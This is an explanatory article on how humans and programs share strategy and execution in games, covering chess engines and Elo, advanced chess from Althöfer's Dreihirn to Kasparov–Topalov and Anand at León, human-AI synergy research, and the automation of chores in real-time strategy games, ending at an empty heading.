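# Human strategy and machine execution in games, from advanced chess to real-time strategy assistants

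## Strategy, execution and the ways a player and a program can share them

In most strategy games a player does two kinds of work. Strategy is the choice of aims and plans, such as what to build, where to fight and which kind of position to seek. Execution, which players also call mechanics, is the physical and attentional work of carrying out a plan, such as timing clicks and controlling single units. A person and a program can share this work and play as one side. Chess players call such a team a centaur, after the half-human creature of Greek myth.

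Most of the history comes from chess and real-time strategy (RTS) games. People have experimented with chess engines as partners since at least the 1980s. In RTS games, all players build an economy and command armies at the same time instead of taking turns. Programs for these games first took over small chores, and language-model assistants now carry out a player's spoken orders.

### How a chess engine finds a move

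A chess engine is a program that searches sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions and recommends a move. The search follows a rule called minimax. White wants the highest score and Black the lowest, so the program looks for the move that leaves White best off after Black's best reply. It examines every move, then every reply, then every answer to those replies. Its depth is the number of half-moves (single moves by either side) it has covered. Finding a forced mate in five moves takes a depth of nine.

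The number of lines grows too fast for a complete search to go far. White has 20 legal moves at the start and usually more by the middle of the game. The developers of Stockfish, a free engine that regularly wins the computer championships, estimate that a complete search would stall at a depth of eight or ten, even at millions of positions a second. Engines therefore drop lines that look poor, search doubtful ones to a shallower depth, and follow important ones, such as checks, deeper. At a depth of 50, Stockfish 15.1 considered an average of about one and a half moves per half-move. This selectivity sometimes makes it miss a short mate that a complete search would have found.

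The score at the end of each line comes from a separate part of the program. Chess experts used to write the scoring rule by hand, but since 2020 a neural network has been able to supply the score. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes one trained on the evaluations of millions of positions. The training data for Stockfish 19, released in 2026, covered hundreds of billions of positions. The developers scale the score so that an advantage of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, while 0.0 between strong engines means an almost certain draw. The score is only a forecast of the result, so a human partner who wants to know the plan behind it has to work that out from the moves.

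### What an Elo difference means

Chess measures strength with Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two players carries information. The difference predicts an expected score, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. The tables of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), give the stronger player an expected score of 0.64 for a lead of 100 points, 0.76 for 200 and 0.92 for 400, and round anything above 735 points up to 1. A common formula stays within two hundredths of the tables:

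E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the rating difference and E the expected score of the higher-rated player.

Ratings are comparable only among players who share opponents. Some lists have put Stockfish above 4000, far beyond any human, but that number comes from games between engines. To place it on the human scale, a person would have to score at least a few draws and wins against it. Draws also compress rating differences. An engine that beats another with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is clearly stronger, but it scores only 58.5 out of 100, a lead of about 60 Elo points. Stockfish's developers typically need tens of thousands of games to measure differences at this level accurately. So if a person adds, say, twenty points to a strong engine, a tournament of a few dozen games will not reveal it.

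### A real-time strategy match

A real-time strategy match starts with a small base and a few workers on a mostly hidden map. The workers gather resources, which the player spends on buildings, research and fighting units. Every purchase delays another. A second base takes time to earn back the resources spent on it, and an early army may win the game before then. The player sees only what their own units can see, a limit called the "fog of war", so they send scouts to find out what the opponent is building. When armies meet, the player steers units in and out of the fight. All this happens at once, and the economy keeps running during battles, but the player can look closely at only one part of the map at a time. In StarCraft, a 1998 game that became the standard test for researchers, each side can command up to 200 units. According to *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and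 Competition in StarCraft*, by Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, the game advances 24 times a second. The situation can therefore change every 42 milliseconds, while a chess player may have several minutes for one move.

Players divide execution into micro and macro. Micro is the detailed control of individual units, mostly in battle, and a player with good micro keeps units alive longer. Macro is running the economy and production, and a player with good macro usually has the larger army. Macro is easy to confuse with strategy. Deciding to open a second base is strategy, while remembering to order a new worker each time one is finished, for the whole match, is macro. Actions per minute (APM), the usual measure of how busy a player is, counts all the commands a player issues, including nervous clicking. A player at 300 APM issues five commands every second.

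A chess engine's search method does not carry over to real-time strategy games. A chess position offers about 35 legal moves, while a survey by Ontañón and colleagues conservatively estimates that StarCraft allows at least 10^50 combinations of orders at each step, too many to search directly. Researchers have instead split the problem into layers. The survey estimates that a strategic plan lasts about three minutes, a tactical one about thirty seconds and a piece of unit control about one second. These layers suggest where a person might hand over to a program.

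### Three divisions of labour

In the simplest arrangement, the program advises and the human decides. Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played this way in León, Spain, in 1998, each with a PC, in a format Kasparov named advanced chess. Kasparov wrote in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that the players could "concentrate on strategic planning" because the engine projected the consequences of the moves they were considering. For example, a player tempted to take a pawn on b2 with the queen can try the capture on the screen, see that the engine's main line ends with the queen trapped, and play something else. The engine does not make the moves, so the player can also ignore a good warning.

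Selection gives the human a narrower role, choosing among moves that programs propose. Althöfer (1985), in *The "Dreihirn"*, described such a team, named after the German for "triple brain". Two chess computers running different programs each proposed a move, and Althöfer, who had played tournament chess for a decade, had to play one of the two. If they agreed, he had no choice. The machines were meant to prevent gross tactical errors while he chose on positional grounds. In a game against a club player, Axel Boldt, the machines proposed two moves at move 28, a knight to c4 and the queen to h4. Althöfer chose the knight. Boldt captured it with his queen, a sacrifice that Althöfer had completely missed. Taking the queen would have allowed mate on g2, and Althöfer's team, playing White, resigned five moves later. Althöfer judged that the queen move would have left the position unclear. The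 machines had failed to prevent a tactical error, and he had chosen the wrong proposal. Under the rules of advanced chess, he could at least have looked for a third move.

In delegation, the player gives an aim, the program chooses the detailed actions, and the player can usually take back control. An RTS player who has decided to rush, meaning to build a small army fast and attack as early as possible, might give the order "attack their base now and surround the defenders". The program would then pick the route, spread the units around the enemy, assign targets and pull damaged units out. The player judges the results instead of approving each move. The kind of error also changes, because an order can leave out something the player took for granted, such as keeping a few units at home.

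### Calculation and dexterity

Chess and RTS games differ in what the program can take over from the player. Moving a chess piece takes no skill, so except in the very fastest games, where seconds count, a chess player has no execution to hand over. The engine instead takes over calculation, working out what follows from a move, which is part of the thinking. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes the early hope for advanced chess as a plausible division of cognitive labour, with tactical calculation and checking for the engine, and strategic judgement, candidate moves and longer plans for the human. But an engine's score covers the whole position, including its strategic side, so its recommended move is a complete answer to the question the human is trying to settle. That answer gets better as engines improve, and nothing in the arrangement reserves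 part of the decision for the person.

In a real-time strategy game, the program can contribute dexterity and attention. It can keep producing workers or move wounded units out of range, but however fast it is, the player still has to decide whether to attack. A player who is slow with a mouse can have excellent ideas about where to fight, and help with execution would let that player carry them out.

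Strategy and execution overlap, though. A player's attention is limited, so choosing whether to watch a battle or tend the economy is itself a strategic decision, which disappears if a program can do both. Ontañón and colleagues note that what a player learns while controlling units in a fight can lead to a change of tactics and then of strategy. A player who has delegated the fight may never learn it. The quality of execution also affects which plans are worth choosing, because a fragile unit that is useless to a clumsy player may be the best purchase in the game for a program with perfect control.

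### Augmentation and synergy

Whether a team of human and program is any good depends on what one compares it with. Write P(H) for the performance of the human alone, P(A) for the program alone and P(H+A) for the two together, all on the same measure. Ciancarini and Pareschi apply two quantities to chess:

Augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

Synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is positive when the team does better than the human alone. Synergy is positive only when the team also does better than the program alone, so in chess a centaur has to outperform its own engine.

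A team can easily have augmentation without synergy. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 55% of the time, the program alone 73%, and people who saw the program's prediction 69%. Augmentation, the team's gain over people alone, was 14 points. Synergy, its gain over the better of the two working alone, was −4 points, so the people would have done better to accept every prediction. The researchers who ran that experiment used the same design for classifying pictures of birds. There, people scored 81%, the program 73% and the team 90%, so augmentation and synergy were both 9 points.

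Across 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, Vaccaro and colleagues found that human-AI combinations did better on average than humans alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two partners alone, by 0.23. On average, combinations did better than the stronger partner when that partner was the human (by 0.46) and worse when it was the program (by 0.54). These averages don't measure how often a combination did better than both partners.

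That last contrast matters most for chess, where the engine is now far stronger than any human. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task overall are also better at judging when to trust the program. In more than 95% of the systems they covered, a human made the final decision after input from the program, which is the advice arrangement. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to the human and the program in advance, the arrangement closest to delegation in an RTS game. Those experiments showed a slightly positive effect (+0.22), but they provided only four measurements, too few to rule out no effect.

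The baseline is also a problem in RTS games, because a program that only carries out orders cannot win a match alone. P(A) is then close to zero, the human is always the better partner, and any augmentation counts as synergy. Synergy is a stricter test than augmentation only if the program could play the whole game itself. Vaccaro and colleagues left out studies that lacked results for each partner alone, so their average is weak evidence about tasks that one partner cannot do alone.

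The design of the experiments may explain part of the poor average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reexamined the same 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people a single session, about 30 trials and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only ten papers included conditions with such feedback. Synergy tended to be higher in those conditions, by 0.34 standard deviations, though the interval just includes zero (−0.01 to 0.69). No study had varied feedback experimentally, so the difference may have other causes. Still, a chess or RTS player learns the result of every game and may play hundreds with the same program, much more practice than most participants in these experiments had.

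## Advanced chess before the internet tournaments, 1972 to 2002

In August 1972 Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI research, suggested in the magazine New Scientist that people and chess programs might play on the same side. Chess already had consultation games, in which two or more people discuss their moves and play as one. Michie imagined a new kind, a partnership "between man and machine", which he thought was made possible by the "brute force" of the programs of the day, meaning their capacity to examine large numbers of positions. Those programs still lost to good club players, so the human would have been much the stronger partner.

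Vernor Vinge, an American mathematician and novelist, put computer-assisted chess tournaments into fiction in *The Peace War* (1984), a novel set in 2048. In an excerpt on the site Worlds Without End, a boy sits down to an arcade game about planetary orbits. An onlooker has never seen anyone attempt that level without a "symbiotic processor", so expert players at some games in the novel routinely rely on machine help.

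Nine years later Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued for the idea in earnest. The paper contrasts building intelligent machines with amplifying human intelligence, and suggests pursuing the second partly by letting teams of people and computers into chess tournaments. Vinge observed that programs could already beat almost everyone, but asked how much work anyone had done on using that power to get something even better. Tournaments for teams might stimulate such work, as letting computers into tournaments had stimulated AI. Vinge also complained that decision-support software was too "oracular", and wanted the user to guide the program as well as receive its answers.

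### Dreihirn from 1985 to the Yusupov match

By 1993, the German mathematician Ingo Althöfer had been running such teams for eight years. In his Dreihirn, or 3-Hirn, two programs each propose a move, and the human may only choose between them. The human enters the opponent's move on both machines, which search independently for as long as the human allows. The human then enters the chosen move on both, so when the programs disagree, one has to continue from a move it did not propose. Both can keep calculating while the opponent thinks.

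A team of one human and two chess programs plays a bad move only if both programs err at once or the human chooses badly between them. This arrangement protects the team most when the programs differ in style, because two copies of one program would nearly always agree and leave the human no choice to make.

In November 1994 Althöfer, who had just moved to Jena, played with Dreihirn in a small tournament against three human players and eight programs. In the third round, playing White against a program called Schach 3.0, his team got a very bad position that he thought most ordinary chess computers would have lost. From the moves the machines suggested, he chose to push a pawn to h3 at move 30 and then to h4 at move 35, and he wrote that this opened a "secret" path to counterplay. Two more pawn moves on that side attacked a black knight, which retreated to the wrong square at move 42, and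 White gave mate at move 58. Althöfer had seen an attack in the machines' suggestions, but it still needed Black's error to succeed, and he reckoned that any average program would have won after that error. The team used 88 minutes and its opponent 143.

He then moved on to grandmasters and varied the method. In 1996 he described "Double Fritz with Boss", in which a single program lists its two best moves and the human chooses between them. Chess Programming Wiki's *Ingo Althöfer* lists a 1997 report of a win by man and machine over the grandmaster Timoshchenko. The best-known match, also in 1997, was against Artur Yusupov, a former candidate for the world championship. Althöfer's team, LIST-3-HIRN, combined the two earlier designs. Two commercial programs each listed several of their best moves, and Althöfer chose from both lists. Althöfer (1998) reported that the team won 5 to 3 over eight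 games. The longer lists gave him more choice than Dreihirn had, but also more chances to make a mistake, since a program's third or fourth move may be a blunder.

This was a remarkable score for an amateur with two shop-bought programs, but it is weak evidence of how much the amateur contributed. The games were shuffle chess, in which the pieces behind the pawns start in random order, so Yusupov could not use his knowledge of openings. Eight games is also a small sample. If two equal sides draw 40% of their games, a given side will score at least five points out of eight about one time in four. And since Yusupov did not play the programs on their own, there is no way to separate Althöfer's contribution from theirs.

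Althöfer went further and claimed, based on several experiments, that an amateur could improve much stronger chess programs by "more than a class". Players usually count a class as 200 rating points, so this would be a large synergy. In the many later experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, teams with a weaker human partner did worse on average than the program alone. Selection may suit a weaker human better than advice, because it leaves fewer opportunities to overrule a good move with a bad one.

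### Kasparov's idea and the game at Las Palmas

Kasparov came to the same kind of partnership as one of the world's top players. He was already describing advanced chess in December 1996, after he beat Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, 4–2 that February and before he lost the rematch 3½–2½ in May 1997. Many accounts wrongly present advanced chess as his response to that loss.

Frederic Friedel of ChessBase, the German company that sells the Fritz engine, gave the evidence for this in a paper on cheating that ChessBase (2001) later republished. At a tournament in Las Palmas, Kasparov had an attacking position against Viswanathan Anand, then the world's second-ranked player. At move 20 he thought for a long time about pushing a pawn to g4. He could not make it work, moved a bishop instead, and drew after six hours. Friedel had been following the game with Fritz in the press room, and he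 told Kasparov that the pawn move won. Kasparov replied that he had seen the move but that it didn't work.

The next day Kasparov used the game to explain advanced chess to the magazine Der Spiegel. With a computer, he said, he would have had the whole line within five minutes: "I would enter g4 and check all the lines. I know where to go." In this account, the grandmaster picks out the one move worth examining and the engine checks whether it works, which gives him the confidence to play it. Kasparov later said that even a signal of "now!" from Friedel at the critical moment would have been enough for him to work out the move himself.

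Kasparov's defeat by Deep Blue may have helped to bring about the match, but it did not give him the idea. He had hoped for another rematch, but IBM closed the project down. Computers had improved very quickly during his career. In Hamburg in 1985 he had played 32 of them simultaneously and won every game. He explained the advanced chess experiment by saying that computers are good at what humans are bad at, and vice versa, so the two should complement each other. He wanted the partnership to raise the level of play above anything seen before, to produce games without blunders that combined accurate tactics with deep strategic plans, and to let the public see how strong players and strong programs think.

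### León, June 1998

Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, in northern Spain, in June 1998, thirteen months after losing to Deep Blue. They played six games, with one hour per player per game. The software was Fritz 5 and ChessBase 7.0, a program for searching several million past games that also let a player call up other engines.

Accounts differ on which software each player used. History of Information's *The First "Advanced" or "Freestyle" or "Centaur" Human & Computer Chess Event* lists Fritz for Kasparov and ChessBase for Topalov. According to a newspaper report from October 1998, both men used both programs, which is more plausible because ChessBase supplies past games and Fritz supplies analysis. A contemporary column also lists a second engine, Genius 7, for Kasparov.

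The players agreed beforehand to consult the database only in the third and fourth games. In the other four, they had engines but had to remember their openings. Engines often rate two candidate moves as equal, and the player then has to choose on strategic grounds. Large screens showed the audience the players' monitors.

Topalov won the first game. Hartston, a chess writer for the British newspaper The Independent, called Kasparov's play in it "rather experimental" and joked that he seemed to listen to his programs less afterwards. Kasparov won the second game, drew the third and won the fourth, for a lead of 2½–1½. He lost one of the last two games and drew the other, so the match ended 3–3.

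The players broke the tie with a single game of five minutes a side, without computers. They followed the opening of the first game, which Kasparov had lost, for 21 moves before Topalov moved a different knight. In the endgame Kasparov gave up a pawn for a knight manoeuvre that attacked two other pawns, took the initiative and won in 52 moves.

### Did the engines cancel Kasparov's advantage?

Shortly before León, Kasparov had beaten Topalov in a match at fast time limits without computers. Kasparov gives the score as 4–0 and Friedel's paper gives it as 5–1, but newspaper reports from the time confirm 4–0. Hartston (1998) reported a 4–0 win in his *Chess* column of 7 May, and The Independent's *Games* column described a four-game match in Sofia, which could not have ended 5–1. Friedel's paper also gives 5–1 as the score of a match in León the following year, so he probably confused the two.

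Kasparov explained the change from 4–0 to 3–3 by writing that his "advantage in calculating tactics had been nullified by the machine". Friedel agreed that Topalov had used Fritz efficiently to defend himself.

The games in Sofia give this some support. In the third, Topalov was a piece ahead against Kasparov, the world champion, but had almost no time left. A quiet pawn move would have given his king room and won. He instead captured on d5 with his rook and had to resign one move later because mate was unavoidable. An engine shows such a mate instantly. Kasparov remarked after León that in advanced chess "it's all over once someone gets a won position", and by that rule Topalov would have won the third game. But an engine would have helped Kasparov too. In the first game he missed a forced win at move 27 and played a move that would have let Topalov stay in the game with the right reply.

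Kasparov's longer memory also gave him an advantage in Sofia. He explained that he had picked an opening from his 1984 match against Anatoly Karpov because Topalov, who was nine at the time, would be too young to remember it. A database removes that advantage. Yet at León, Kasparov scored 1½ out of 2 in the games with databases and 1½ out of 4 in the games without them. The sample is tiny, but it gives no sign that the database was what hurt him.

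Chance could account for much of the rest. Suppose that Kasparov was 100 rating points stronger than Topalov, which is plausible given that he was rated 50 points above Anand at the end of 1996. His expected score would be 0.64 a game. If the two drew 40% of their games, he would win 44% and lose 16%. He would then win all four games of a four-game match about one time in 27, and fail to win a six-game match about one time in four. On these assumptions, the result in Sofia was unusual, and the even score in León needs no special explanation. León also allowed an hour a game, more than most fast chess. The extra time would help a player who had lost from a winning position for lack of time, with or without an engine.

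Kasparov wrote that human creativity became "even more paramount" once the engines had taken over the tactics. If so, the world champion's better strategy should have mattered more than before, and he should still have won. Perhaps most of his superiority over Topalov lay in calculation after all. Or perhaps the arrangement did not work as planned, since he admitted that the games were "far from perfect" and that the players had little time to consult their machines. The match result is consistent with both explanations. Judging the quality of the moves is a better test, and Kenneth Regan, an American computer scientist, later included games from León in an analysis of that kind.

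### Scorn, and Kasparov's reply

Hartston called the match "curious", and Polhill (1998), in *Chess*, another column in The Independent, called it "an utterly futile exercise". The organisers had named the event Ajedrez del Futuro, "chess of the future", and Polhill suggested Ajedrez del Estupido. He wrote that a world champion who needed a computer to help him think ought to consider retiring, and that the only decent chess had come in the playoff, when neither man had time to plug in his laptop.

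Beneath the abuse is an argument that people watch chess to see what a human mind can find, and no longer know whom to admire if that mind has help. Kasparov replied, in remarks after the match and in his later essay, that the help frees players to plan rather than making them idle. Since both players had the same help, an advantage still had to come from a new idea. He also said that the experiment had helped spectators understand what was going on, as he had hoped.

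The essay also discusses a common consolation for chess fans, that people still hold footraces although cars are faster. Kasparov called this analogy spurious because cars do not help anyone run faster, while computers do affect how well humans play chess. His point answers the charge of futility better than the match did, since a player who studies with an engine learns from it, whether or not anyone wants to watch the two play together. But it supports training with computers, whereas Polhill had objected only to using them during a game.

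### Anand's run, 1999 to 2002

León continued to hold advanced chess events, and for three years Anand won all of them. In 1999 he beat Karpov, the former world champion, 5 to 1. Both players used ChessBase 7.0 and the Hiarcs 7.32 engine. According to ChessBase, Karpov had little experience operating a computer, while Anand was one of the world's most skilled users of its software. Anand therefore got more help from the same equipment because he had a skill that no chess player had needed before. Friedel called the match an unplanned experiment of man and computer against man.

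Karpov was also struggling without computers. In June 1998, while Kasparov and Topalov were playing in León, he was losing a fast match to Judit Polgar in Budapest. He got into time trouble in one game and ran out of time in another, in a probably winning position. Having to operate unfamiliar software would make things worse for a player already struggling with the clock. Anand might well have beaten him easily even without computers.

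Friedel was also convinced that a player like Anand, checking the crucial lines with a computer, performed at a level above 3000 Elo. Anand's rating at Las Palmas had been 2735, so the computer would have added more than 250 points. Friedel gave no measurement to support this claim, and his company sold the software. Games between two assisted players could not have measured the gain, because neither side played without a computer.

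According to *Chess of the Future -or- Chess of the Past?*, a post on the blog Chess for All Ages, the 2000 and 2001 events were knockouts, and Anand won both. In 2002 he lost a match in León to Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's world title two years earlier. Afterwards Anand said that people tend to overestimate the computer's importance in these competitions. A player could do a lot with the machine, he said, but "you still have to play good chess". He thought he had more or less done so except in the third game, and that he couldn't afford even one lapse in so short a match against an opponent as solid as Kramnik.

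Anand had won more of these events than anyone, so his opinion carries weight, but he handled the software so easily that he may have underrated the value of that skill. The format also made the computer's contribution look small, because both players always had similar machines and the strength these added largely cancelled out in the score. To measure that contribution, an organiser would have had to admit unaided players and engines playing alone to the same event, as the PAL/CSS freestyle tournaments did from 2005.

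## Real-time strategy games hand chores to the program, 1992 to 2010

At León, Kasparov and Topalov added programs to a game that had always been played without them, and critics asked what was left for the players. Real-time strategy games had help built into the interface. It took over parts of the execution and left the plan to the player, and nobody called it cheating because both sides had the same interface. Designers still disagreed about how much it should take over, because some thought execution was part of the contest.

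### Selecting an army

Dune II, by Westwood Studios of Las Vegas, set the pattern for the genre in 1992. The Digital Antiquarian's *A Dialog in Real Time (Strategy)* describes a player who gave fairly high-level orders, such as "harvest there" or "defend this building". After one order, a harvester would fill up, drive to the refinery, unload and go back for more without further direction. Battles took far more work. The player could select only one unit at a time, so an attack by a dozen tanks needed a dozen separate orders.

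Warcraft (1994), made by Blizzard, a Californian company whose staff played Dune II in their lunch breaks, let players select several units at once by dragging a box around them. In Code of Honor's *The making of Warcraft part 1*, the lead programmer, Patrick Wyatt, recalls taking the idea from drawing programs he had used to design wine cellars for his father's business. At first the box could hold any number of units. After many arguments the team set the limit at four, so that players would have to think about where they placed their troops instead of gathering a mob and sending it in. The limit also helped with traffic jams, like the one that GamesRadar+'s *The making of Warcraft* describes when Wyatt sent fifty units across the map together. He thought the limit was right at the time but later conceded that four was perhaps too low.

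Other games chose other limits. Dor (2024), in *Starcraft*, a history of Blizzard's 1998 game, gives an example of what a group order costs. The player drags a box around twelve Zerglings, which are small, fast fighters, presses A for attack, and clicks on an enemy base on the minimap, a small overview of the battlefield. That makes three actions. If every group needs three, an attack by 36 units costs the following:

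| Game | Units per selection | Groups | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dune II (1992) | 1 | 36 | 108 |
| Warcraft (1994) | 4 | 9 | 27 |
| Command & Conquer (1995) | no limit | 1 | 3 |
| Warcraft II (1995) | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| StarCraft (1998) | 12 | 3 | 9 |

The exact commands differed from game to game, so the table shows only the effect of the selection limit. At 60 actions per minute, 108 actions take almost two minutes, and the first tanks may be destroyed before the last ones start moving. StarCraft's limit of twelve units was also deliberate, and some reviewers criticised it because Command & Conquer had had no limit three years earlier.

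Other features removed smaller chores. Warcraft's soldiers hit back when attacked, while Dune II's could stand still and die if the player hadn't ordered them to fight. Command & Conquer players could save a view of the map and return to it with one key. In Warcraft II, a right-click gave whatever order made most sense, so right-clicking a gold mine sent a selected worker to mine it. Warcraft II also dropped the rule that buildings needed roads, which Wyatt came to regard as the first game's greatest flaw. StarCraft sounded an alert when an attack began, and the space bar moved the view there. Warcraft III (2002) displayed an icon for idle workers, but the player still had to give them work.

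Blizzard left some work to the player. In Dune II, Warcraft and Command & Conquer, any place a unit had seen stayed visible for the rest of the match. Warcraft II showed only an outdated picture of any place no unit was currently watching, so players had to keep scouting. The Digital Antiquarian describes this as perhaps the sequel's most vital improvement. Scouting takes clicks, as mining does, but what a scout finds can change the player's plan, while a worker standing beside a gold mine has only one sensible thing to do.

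### One production round from eight barracks

StarCraft limited players more with buildings than with units, because they could select only one building at a time. To train a marine, a type of infantry, the player selects a barracks and then presses M, according to Liquipedia's *Hotkeys & Shortcuts*. Training one marine at each of eight barracks therefore takes 16 actions. The player can assign each barracks its own number key to avoid moving the view back to base during a battle, but pressing the number is also an action, so the total stays at 16.

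StarCraft II (2010) lets a player assign all eight barracks to one key. Each press of the marine key then orders one marine from the selected barracks with the shortest queue. A round of eight marines therefore takes nine actions, one to select the group and eight to order the marines. If a single press ordered a marine from every selected barracks, the round would take two.

If a marine takes 15 seconds to train, the player must order four rounds a minute. Keeping eight barracks working then takes 64 actions per minute (APM) with separate selection, 36 with a shared key, and 8 with a shared key and one press for all barracks. Sharing a key therefore saves 28 APM under StarCraft II's rule and 56 with the single press. Dor puts casual players at 30 to 60 APM and professionals at 250 to 350 or more. On these figures, a casual StarCraft player could not keep eight barracks working even by doing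 nothing else, while a professional at 300 APM would spend about a fifth of all actions on it.

A StarCraft player can cut the work by queueing five marines in each barracks, the most that the game allows. This takes six actions per building every 75 seconds, or about 38 APM for all eight. But the game charges 50 minerals for each marine when it is ordered. Four waiting marines in each of eight barracks tie up 1,600 minerals, the price of four command centers, the building that starts a new base. Freeing those minerals is worth the extra clicking, so a good player returns every round and orders one marine at a time. StarCraft II made this easier but gave players other routine tasks to remember, which led to a separate dispute.

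### Orders that stay in force

Cavedog Entertainment's Total Annihilation, released in 1997, a year before StarCraft, reduced such work much further. Holding down Shift let the player give a unit a list of orders, and PC Gamer's *The making of Supreme Commander* explains that these could include construction as well as movement. The player could lay out a whole base in advance and leave the commander, the robot that puts up the first buildings, to build it. Units could also follow a standing order to patrol a route, which they repeated until the player changed the order.

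Factories worked similarly. According to the fan guide *What is this Total Annihilation RTS game all about?*, a factory built a list of units unattended and gave each one a destination and instructions on how to behave towards enemies. The player no longer had to find every new tank outside the factory and send it somewhere. Long lists were practical because Total Annihilation deducted a unit's cost gradually while the factory was building it. A tank waiting in the queue tied up no resources, so players no longer had the reason they had in StarCraft to order marines one at a time.

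The designer, Chris Taylor, recalled in Wizwords' *Behind the Scenes* that he also wanted players to give orders on the radar map and to judge what the enemy was doing from the movement of the blips. A GameSpot reviewer thought the game relied more on careful planning than on constant clicking, since the player could queue minor tasks and attend to more important ones, but nobody measured the difference. The design has lasted, and researchers have since used Beyond All Reason, a free game in the same tradition, as a test bed for AI.

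Taylor later founded Gas Powered Games and made Supreme Commander (2007). He distinguished strategy, which happens before a battle, from tactics, which happen during it, and thought most of the genre was tactical. In Shacknews' *Chris Taylor Interview*, he argued that nobody can form a massive plan if the two armies meet after five or six minutes. He therefore enlarged the battlefield, to as much as 81 kilometres on a side, and provided an interface that could handle armies of hundreds of units.

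Taylor said in MCV's *Chris Taylor talks strategy* that strategic zoom was the key element. Turning the mouse wheel takes the player from a close view of one robot to a view of the entire map, and THQ Nordic's *Instruction Manual* for the game explains that the player can also give orders from there. This removes most of the scrolling that earlier games required. Players still have to divide their attention, because they cannot steer a single tank through a fight while viewing the whole map.

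Other features replaced a series of orders with one lasting arrangement. Lead designer Bradley Rebh explained the ferry system in GameSpot's *Supreme Commander Updated Q&A*. The player selects an air transport, chooses the ferry order and clicks on a destination, and the transport drops a beacon. The player then selects a group of land units and right-clicks the beacon. The units drive to it, and the transport carries them to the destination, one load at a time, until none are left. More transports can join the route, and the player can bend it around anti-aircraft guns. If a factory sends its new tanks to the beacon, they reach the front without further orders.

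In Supreme Commander, the player can order a coordinated attack, and the program times two groups of units to arrive together. To coordinate tanks and bombers, for example, the player sends the tanks, selects the bombers, holds Shift and double right-clicks on the tanks' attack order. If the tanks needed three minutes to reach an enemy factory and the bombers needed forty seconds, the player would otherwise have to remember to launch the bombers two minutes and twenty seconds after the tanks, whatever else was happening.

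Factories could repeat a list of units endlessly, so production needed no further input once the player had set up the list. Engineers could help a factory build faster, and a support commander, a powerful late-game builder, rebuilt any structure it was assisting if the enemy destroyed it. Taylor also simplified the economy so that players could concentrate on the front. But larger wars gave players more to manage. In the comments on Rebh's interview, one player asked whether managing the base took too much attention away from the army, and another replied that queueing with Shift solved the problem. Standing orders could also go out of date, as when a ferry kept following its route after the enemy had put guns beneath it, until the player noticed.

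### What units decide for themselves

All of this depends on units acting sensibly without supervision. Their most basic decision is which enemy to attack. StarCraft's units fire at any enemy they see and may chase it unless the player has ordered them to hold position. Dor points out that a Photon Cannon, a defensive building, protects workers from a raid without orders, which gives the player time to react. Chasing is riskier because it can lead units into an ambush. Warcraft players sent out a single unit as a "puller" to lure the computer's soldiers into one, and according to one player's guide, this worked every time.

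Units also choose their own routes, which players call pathfinding. Pathfinding in StarCraft was weak, particularly for the Dragoon, a bulky four-legged walker. A reader who commented on Wayward Strategy's *Playing Pieces, or Free Agents?*, an essay about how independent units should be, described a pathfinding failure in StarCraft II. The reader queued a series of attacks on an enemy base, freeing their attention for something else. The first marine to come within range stopped to shoot, the others could not find a way around him, and the enemy killed many of them while they bumped into each other.

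The same reader gave two favorable examples from Command & Conquer 3 (2007). In one, infantry guarding a bridge ran behind its railings when a tank approached, so the tank could not run them over, and returned to their post after other defenders destroyed it. In the other, a Titan, a large walking machine, stepped forward and crushed a light tank instead of exchanging fire, which the reader thought saved the Titan about a quarter of its health. Some games let the player decide in advance how much initiative a unit should have. In StarCraft II, workers can be set to repair damaged units near their patrol route automatically and then resume the patrol, according to Liquipedia's *Micro (StarCraft)*.

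Retreat is harder to automate, because whether a squad should run depends on why the player put it there. Soldiers holding a bridge while a base gets ready may have to stay and die, and the program can't tell this from their situation alone. Most games have therefore left retreat to the player. In Company of Heroes (2006), infantry dive for cover by themselves, and heavy fire can pin them so that they stop responding normally. The player can always order a full retreat, but the squad then runs to headquarters and accepts no other order until it arrives.

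### Companies and bounties

Kohan: Immortal Sovereigns (TimeGate Studios, 2001) removed the player's control over individual soldiers and made the company the smallest unit the player could command. The player assembles each company at a settlement from four front-line soldiers of one kind, two supporting soldiers such as archers or clerics, and a captain or hero to lead them. The player then decides where the company goes and in which formation, which trades marching speed against fighting strength.

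Each company has a circle around it called its zone of control. When an enemy enters it, the soldiers start fighting and pick their own targets. The player can bring up another company or order a withdrawal, but cannot pull one wounded swordsman out of the line. If the company's morale breaks, it runs away without an order. Once it is back within supply range of a friendly settlement, it replaces its dead automatically. Settlements produce resources without any workers to direct. This removes most of the micro and much of the macro, leaving the player to decide what kinds of company to raise, which settlements to protect and when to withdraw.

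In Majesty (2000), by Cyberlore Studios, the player rules a fantasy kingdom, builds guilds and pays them to recruit heroes, but cannot tell a hero where to go. The program decides when heroes explore, hunt monsters, shop, rest or run away. The player can influence them by placing a flag with a gold reward on a monster's lair or an unexplored area. Each hero weighs the reward against the danger and its own inclinations. Rogues care a great deal about money, for instance, while rangers like to explore. If no one goes, the player can raise the reward. Heroes spend their earnings on weapons and potions in the kingdom's shops, and tax collectors bring part of the money back to the treasury to fund more rewards.

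Populous (1989) had already used such indirect control. Its player is a god who reshapes the land while villagers build houses and fight mostly by themselves. In Majesty, the player influences heroes by offering bounties but, unlike most players who delegate, can never take control back. A bounty flag on a dangerous lair may attract a beginner who dies there, and the player can only watch or spend more gold on a helpful spell. Majesty players therefore have to predict what their own heroes will do when they plan, while StarCraft players mainly need to predict their opponent.

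### Obedient pieces and free agents

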